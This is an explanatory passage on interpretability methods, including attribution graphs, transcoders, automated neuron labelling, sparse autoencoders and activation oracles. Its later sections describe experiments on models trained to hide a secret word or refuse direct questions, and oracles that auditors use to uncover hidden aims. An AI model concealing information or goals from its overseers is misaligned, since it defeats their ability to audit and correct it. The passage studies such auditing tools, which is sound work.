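It is unclear whether students' trust rose with fidelity. Zhang and colleagues use depth as a proxy for fidelity and don't report the measured fidelity of any tree. Students were about equally accurate with all three trees, which suggests that the trees gave similar answers. If so, students trusted the deeper trees more for some other reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students who had worked hard to use a deep tree may have been reluctant to call the system untrustworthy.

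An experiment with trees of equal depth and different fidelity could distinguish between these explanations. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, by contrast, fidelity hardly varied, yet trust depended heavily on which features the explanation mentioned. I would not expect people to notice low fidelity unless the drawing displays it.

Students shown either of the two shallower trees also trusted the AI less than students shown no tree. The difference may be due to chance, since each group had only about 14 people, but a very simple tree could plausibly make a good model look crude.

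### Attribution graphs

Language models have no fixed list of input features to put in columns, so researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead draw the internal steps behind a single output. The diagram, called an attribution graph, shows which internal features influenced which others on the way to that output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024.

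#### Replacing part of the network

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. The MLP's units are hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues train a more readable substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, which contains millions of features. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

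If *a*(*k*) lists how strongly the features at layer *k* are active, the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer *ℓ* is

*ŷ*(*ℓ*) = *W*(1→*ℓ*)*a*(1) + *W*(2→*ℓ*)*a*(2) + … + *W*(*ℓ*→*ℓ*)*a*(*ℓ*)

where the *W*s are tables of learned weights. Training minimises

Σ ‖*ŷ*(*ℓ*) − *y*(*ℓ*)‖² + penalty

where *y*(*ℓ*) is the real MLP output, and the penalty grows as more features become active. The penalty keeps most features at zero. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active on a typical token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

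A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still reports agreement of about 50%.

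A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time isn't a good basis for an explanation, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and, at every token and layer, add an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation of it.

The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is because the error nodes contain whatever the transcoder failed to capture. Even a useless transcoder would produce an exact match, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

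#### Computing and pruning the graph

With attention fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is how active the source feature is and *w* is the strength of the connection. These contributions are the arrows, or edges, of the graph.

An example with invented numbers shows how to trace influence back to the prompt. Suppose the output "Austin" receives 6 units of input from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 from an error node. The "Texas" feature gets 8 units from the word "Dallas" and 2 from an error node. The "say a capital" feature gets all its input from the word "capital". The word "Dallas" then accounts for 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the influence on the output and "capital" for 30%. Error nodes account for the other 22%, with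 10 percentage points coming directly and 12 through the "Texas" feature.

The share that researchers can trace back to the prompt's words, here 78%, is the graph's replacement score. In a full graph, they convert each node's inputs to shares, ignoring minus signs, and put them in a matrix *A*. They then add up the paths of every length:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix.

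Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output, keeps the top nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes.

Pruning a graph makes it easier to read but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a completeness score, which is the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes or pruned nodes. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

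#### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have identified the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The main part of the graph, much simplified, looks like this:

```
"capital" ---> say a capital ---+
                                +---> say Austin ---> "Austin"
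"Dallas" ----> Texas -----------+
```

Each step in the middle stands for several features that the researchers grouped by hand. One of the "Texas" features, for instance, responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only its connection with the state matters here. The full graph also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

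The graph describes the corrected replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features inside the original.

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
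| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from a graph of the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The last result is the most convincing, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to answer "Sacramento".

The experiment doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on the "Texas" step, though. It required pushing features well beyond switching them off, to negative multiples of their usual strength, and some swaps involving places other than US states needed an even stronger push. A feature can change an answer when pushed this hard and still play a modest part in the unaltered model.

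### Testing the graphs on the original network

Some of these intervention results are nearly guaranteed. If the graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, because the researchers calculated the arrow from the same fixed connections through which A affects B. Tests of effects further along the graph, especially on the model's final output, are more informative.

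In one such test, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", ending the second with "rabbit". The graph suggested that the model had candidate rhymes ready at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green". They tried this at different tokens, and the final word changed only when they did it at the line break, as the graph implied. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

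The result for arithmetic was less clear. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The model does seem to have a separate path for the last digit, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when someone interferes with that path.

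In broader tests of their 18-layer model on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features to test first.

A stricter test made the same change inside the original and the corrected replacement, then compared how the change spread. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over later layers. Larger transcoders match the original's outputs more often, yet they did slightly worse on this test. I find this the most worrying result in the paper, because it suggests that building larger transcoders to match outputs better won't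 necessarily make the graphs more faithful.

Feature labels need testing too. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Munigety used a related method to find 15 features that responded strongly to particular names. The model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts with all 15 switched off. Among such features, the most selective tended to have the weakest effect on the answer. Someone who labelled them from example texts alone would probably have overestimated their importance.

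### When a graph explains little

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does.

A common reason these graphs fail is that they don't explain attention. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depends on which tokens the model attends to, and the method copies the attention patterns from the original model. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain these patterns and add them to the graphs.

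Error nodes can also make up most of a graph. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graph at least showed that part of the explanation was missing, which a plausible explanation in words might not have done.

The graphs also take time to read. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced person usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the manual work by grouping related features automatically. Ameisen and colleagues had tried automatic grouping, but found no single method that worked for every graph.

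Other groups can now make their own graphs. Anthropic released its software in May 2025 for use on models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

Training the transcoder takes the most computation, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for it. Training one for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, took 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The library's graphs for that model and GPT-2 have replacement scores of about 0.8, so error nodes account for about a fifth of the influence on the output.

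### The same output by a different route

The main objection to attribution graphs is that the replacement model may reach the original model's output in a different way. Šekrst and Geld use the Texas example to argue that a graph primarily explains the replacement model. They compare this model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse that stands in for a human patient. Findings from the mouse apply to the patient only if the two work alike in the relevant respect.

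The transcoder has to imitate the MLP output at every layer, so it has less freedom than a surrogate that matches only final answers. But Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different mechanism from the model's.

The cross-layer transcoder's design makes this more likely, because a feature at an early layer can write directly to every later one. Suppose a network goes from Dallas to Texas at one layer and from Texas to Austin at the next. A single "Dallas" feature could write the "Texas" output at the first of these layers and the "Austin" output at the second. This would reproduce both outputs with one active feature instead of two, and the training penalty is lower when fewer features are active. The graph would then show a direct link from Dallas to Austin and leave out the Texas step.

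In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this problem in a small logical model whose true steps were known. The transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour. Common penalties on active features encouraged this rewrite. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

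Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case themselves. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer version showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this chain.

This bias makes the direct link from Dallas to Austin more doubtful than the intermediate "Texas" step. A transcoder that tends to remove intermediate steps would produce the direct link even if the network had no shortcut. It is unlikely to have added a "Texas" step that the network lacks, and the Sacramento result supports that step independently.

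Error nodes only partly address the objection. They show how much of the original's activity the transcoder failed to reproduce on a prompt, so a graph dominated by them is clearly unreliable. But they can't reveal a wrong route that reproduces the activity correctly, as in the rewritten Dallas example, where the error nodes would be zero.

Interventions are better evidence because, as Šekrst and Geld note, researchers measure the effects in the original model's output. A replacement model that used an entirely different mechanism would be unlikely to predict those effects repeatedly. But the tests so far are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once, try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Such a result can confirm that a group of features matters without confirming each arrow in the drawing.

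Some researchers avoid the replacement model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which identifies the signals that cause attention to connect two tokens, using a single run of the original network. This removes the risk of drawing the wrong model. As a precaution, researchers who still want a transcoder graph can make one with each type of transcoder and test the original network wherever the two graphs differ.

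## Having a language model label the parts of a network

Readers can't interpret the features in an attribution graph until somebody labels them, and people can't label millions of features by hand. Instead, a language model reads passages on which one part of the target network is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Someone still has to check whether each description is right, and people don't have time to check millions of them.

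### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the labelling and the checking. Their target model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and their explainer was the much larger GPT-4. They labelled neurons, the individual units in the target model's MLPs. A neuron produces one number for each token, its activity. The procedure for each neuron has three steps:

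1. A program runs a large collection of text through the target model and records the neuron's activity on every token. GPT-4 reads the passages with the highest activity and writes a label.
2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It gets the label and some test passages, without the neuron's real activity, and predicts the activity on each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between predicted and real activity, which is the label's score. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together, and about 0 if the label is no help.

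Suppose GPT-4 has labelled a neuron "days of the week", and the test passage is "We met on Monday morning". With invented numbers, the scoring might look like this:

| | We | met | on | Monday | morning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Predicted from "days and times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.97 |

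For predicted activity *p* and real activity *a*, with averages *p̄* and *ā*, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*a* − *ā*) / √[Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*a* − *ā*)²]

Every row in the table averages 2, so the first label scores 40/√(80 × 32) = 0.79. Its score is lower because the neuron is also active on "morning". The second label covers both words and scores 0.97.

Correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 1 and 1 for the last two words would score as well as 5 and 5. Bills and colleagues therefore had a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe. It replaces the neuron's real activity with the simulated activity and measures how much the target model's predictions change. For comparison, it also replaces the real activity with the neuron's average:

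ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activity) / (change with average activity)

If using the average changes the predictions by 10 units and using the simulation changes them by 4, the score is 0.6. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

The researchers labelled all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, whose labels captured more than half of the variation in activity. Scores also fell sharply when the neurons came from larger models.

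Bills and colleagues searched one layer for weighted combinations of neurons that would be easy to explain. These combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in that layer. Part of this improvement was to be expected, because the search adjusted each combination to raise its own score. Still, the result suggested that single neurons might be the wrong thing to label.

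### How a wrong label gets a high score

Even the labels with high scores were often wrong. Each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activity and five chosen at random. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the test can detect this only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of detecting the error is about 0.5%, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score.

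The choice of passages also affects the label. An explainer shown only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly has no evidence of what activates it weakly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed that labels written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but failed more often on passages with weaker activity. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activity were better on average, though some were too vague to be useful.

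Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To look for false positives, they had a language model write 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. To look for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

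Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and the labels covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in the test sentences. It was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence that mentioned no day. Among these 300 labels, those with higher scores did not tend to have fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1).

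Some of the errors come from the wording. More than 30% of all the labels contain "related to", and a reader can't tell whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language than in English.

#### From activity to effect

A label can also correctly describe when a neuron is active without showing what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "full stops" would fit whether the neuron causes later layers to capitalise the next word or adds one to a count of sentences.

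Huang and colleagues tested the effects of neurons by copying their activity from one prompt to another. For example, they had the target model complete "The capital of Canada is" but set its location neurons to the values they had for a prompt about France. If those neurons carry the location, the model should answer "Paris". They tried this on several tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels, at random, or by a direct measure of how closely their activity tracked the relevant words.

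On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Number neurons did somewhat better than random, but still far worse than neurons chosen by the direct measure, which had the advantage of using the words in the test prompts. The comparison with random neurons is more damaging, because it means that on most tasks the labels were little help in deciding which neurons to edit. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as the label implied.

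### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one explanation, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions.

Suppose three neurons respond to pictures as follows:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
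|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No neuron has a simple label, since neuron 1 responds to both cats and cars. But the activation (3, 1, 2) is exactly two parts of a "cat" pattern plus one part of a "car" pattern, and both patterns are easy to label.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such patterns without anyone specifying them in advance. It has many more features than the activation has entries, and it rebuilds each activation *x* from a few of them:

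*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *dᵢ* is the pattern for feature *i*, *aᵢ* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Researchers train the autoencoder much like the transcoders behind attribution graphs, except that it learns to reconstruct its own input activation instead of an MLP's output. The autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues used had up to 262,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at a time.

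Paulo and colleagues found that labels for these features scored much higher than labels for neurons, but the features leave out part of the original activation. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's version usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Correct labels for every feature in such an autoencoder would therefore still miss much of what the model uses.

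### Labelling features by the million

The cost of labelling so many features became a serious obstacle. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' paper, estimated that its open-source software could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The later paper uses the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer and gives it 40 short passages per feature, with the active tokens marked.

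Most of the saving comes from having the scoring model answer simpler questions about each passage instead of predicting a number for every token.

| Test | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activity on every token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
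| Detection | Judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Compares numerical summaries of the label and the passage | about $50 | 0.32 |

The human ratings cover only 81 labels, so the small differences between the first three tests may not mean much. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test, because each detects different errors. A label that identifies the right words but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

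None of these tests fully solves the "2001" problem. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random passages seldom contain "stop" in any other context, so testing the label on them rarely exposes the mistake. When EleutherAI asked a model to write new sentences from the labels alone, the sentences it wrote for a significant fraction of the labels did not activate the corresponding features.

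Some features can't be sensibly labelled from the text that activates them. One was active on a jumble of function words and punctuation, but it made the model more likely to write "she" or "her" next. For such features, Paulo and colleagues turn the feature up while the model writes, and test whether the label is easier to guess from the resulting text. Features that did badly on fuzzing did slightly better on this test, so a low fuzzing score may mean that the explainer based its label on the feature's input when it should have used the feature's effect on the output.

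### The dispute over readable neurons

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable after all. He had the original idea for the 2023 OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an AI startup. If he is right, researchers and the AI agents that run experiments for them can study a network's neurons directly instead of relying on a replacement model, which might reach the same output by a different route.

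Cammarata's first evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. He retrained the network with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons to be easily readable. He also now thinks that a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

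The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each one a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. When a neuron seems to have unrelated jobs, he usually finds that one grew out of another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

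Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the figure, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two readable poles. The 90% therefore can't be compared with the 1.7% from 2023, which measured how well short labels predicted activity in a different model.

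Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, published more detailed evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents experiment on neurons in another Qwen model and write descriptions. A second model, given only a description, could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This figure may be too high, because the comparison was with random text, which rarely includes near misses such as "2001".

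Their other test is more convincing because it measures effects. Switching a neuron off damages the target model's predictions, and putting back activity simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. That result covers only high activity, which Tigges and colleagues argue matters most, since removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

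#### Unrelated inputs, related outputs

Part of the disagreement comes from judging neurons by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron's automatic label, based on its inputs, doesn't mention the name.

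Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's conclusion but counts against the usual way of writing labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they also tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

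Other researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who worked on Huang and colleagues' tests, considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to Newsroom America's account of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone could know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of how they work together. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

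Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects superposition in the activations that pass from layer to layer, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons. She thinks interference between features would create too much noise if it happened everywhere. If she is right, agents could read neurons directly, while researchers might still need sparse autoencoders for the activations.

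Another problem is that explaining a single prediction takes more labels as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to label. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Tigges and colleagues' removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token.

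### From labels to a decision

Even a complete set of correct labels would not explain a decision. Suppose two lenders' networks each have a neuron for "missed payment" and another for "large loan". Each neuron outputs 1 when its label applies and 0 otherwise, and each network adds its two outputs. The first network refuses an applicant when the total is at least 1, and the second only when it is 2. The labels are identical and correct in both networks, but the first refuses an applicant with a missed payment and a small loan, while the second approves the same applicant.

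In a language model, far more parts contribute to each answer. After Tigges and colleagues removed the weak activity from the Qwen model they studied, it still used 320 neurons per layer for each token. Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. To explain an answer, a researcher also needs to know how these neurons are connected, and an attribution graph can show some of those connections.

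## Training a model to put internal states into words

Activation readers are meant to describe what a model was representing at a particular token in a conversation. A neuron's label can't do this because it summarises many passages. A reader is usually a copy of the target model with extra training, because a copy already encodes information in much the same way.

Training a model to describe another model's activations is difficult because nobody has correct descriptions to train it on. People can't look at the thousands of numbers in an activation and describe them the way they can caption a photograph. Researchers have tried training the model on questions whose answers they know from the input text, or rewarding it for descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activation.

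### Questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt took the question-and-answer approach in *LatentQA* (2024). They built their training data from conversations in which the target model has a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The instruction supplies the answer to a question like "What is the assistant's tone?", so the researchers can train a reader model to give that answer from the target model's activations alone. The reader model uncovered hidden instructions better than the probes it was compared with, which are small classifiers that each detect one property of an activation.

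In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers, which they call activation oracles, on a wider mix of about a million examples. They added yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also had the readers predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations, a task that can use any text and needs no labels.

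#### Inserting an activation

An oracle's prompt looks like this:

```
Layer 18: ? ? ?   Is this a positive sentiment?
```

The three question marks after the colon are placeholders for three activations from layer 18 of the target model. The oracle begins to process the prompt like any other text, so each placeholder gets an activation *h* of its own. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the target model's activation *v*, rescaled to the same length as *h*:

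*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of the vector *h*. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. If *v* is (0, 20), the software shrinks it to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). The oracle's remaining layers process this sum as usual to produce the answer.

The rescaling lets one oracle handle activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in length. It also removes the length of *v*, so the oracle receives only its direction. Karvonen and colleagues add *v* instead of overwriting *h* because overwriting made the activations grow far too large during training.

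#### What oracles can recover

The hardest tests concern information that is missing from the text. One used 20 copies of the open model Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internal states.

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on made-up biographies of 100 people. The oracle received a model's activations on the sentence "My name is" followed by one of the names, and answered questions such as what the person's favourite food was. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The oracles can't have got these answers by reconstructing the text, because it contained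 only a name.

These scores are low, and simpler methods sometimes do better. The models with invented biographies answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when researchers asked them directly. Reading activations is mainly worthwhile when a model won't give the answer itself.

#### Wording and confidence

An oracle's answers also depend on the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10%. For example, they could ask why the assistant gave an answer, or whether it did so out of ethical concern. The second version suggests a reason, and an oracle can build a plausible story around it.

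Oracles' answers rarely express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, using the secret-word task with four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The last column of the table gives the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so at 50% the confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

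| Source of the confidence | Accuracy of answers | Correct answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 40–53% |
| Probability of the label "very high" among five confidence labels | 22–43% | 64–81% |
| Probability the oracle gave to its answer | 22–43% | 67–91% |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 72–89% |
| Probability of each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 92–96% |

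The confidence score an oracle writes down is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle gave a score of 100 for nearly every answer, and another gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appears works much better. In one pair of examples where the secret word was "blue", the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, but the right answer appeared 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%.

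Choosing from a list of candidates also makes the oracle more accurate. When it answers freely, it often writes a generic word such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of the cases where the free answer contained none of the 20 words, scoring the candidates found the right one, so the oracle had information that its written answer left out. But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden aim has no list of candidates, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend repeated sampling in that case.

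#### Blind spots from training

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training the oracle on the suspect model itself made its answers worse, contrary to what an auditor might expect. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on each copy. For copies that still gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word game, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. The figure was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

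A probe on the oracle's activations could still identify the word, so the information was inside the oracle but was lost on the way to the output. When the researchers undid the oracle's extra training in layers 18 to 23 only, the probability of the right word rose again. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training but was never the answer to a question.

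The differences were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse direct questions, and every oracle performed poorly on those copies. Even so, an auditor who has the original model would do better to train the oracle on that model.

### Natural language autoencoders

Question-answering readers can train only on questions with known answers, and the auditor has to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to avoid both problems. An NLA consists of two models:

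```
activation --> verbalizer --> description --> reconstructor --> rebuilt activation
```

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. It is prompted to describe an activation, which the software inserts in place of one of the prompt's tokens. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It receives only the description, and a learned formula turns its last activation into an estimate of the original.

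If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the average squared error

*L* = E[‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²]

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[‖*h* − *h̄*‖²]

where *h̄* is the average activation. This is the *R*² used earlier for surrogates, applied to activations, so an FVE of 0.70 means that the reconstructor's squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

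#### The warm start

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because its inputs have never included an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training. They cut passages off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. After this training, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

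Claude writes these summaries from the text alone, without access to the activations, so the verbalizer begins by imitating one model's guesses about what another might represent. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

#### Reinforcement learning

In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions and gets a reward for each:

reward = −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

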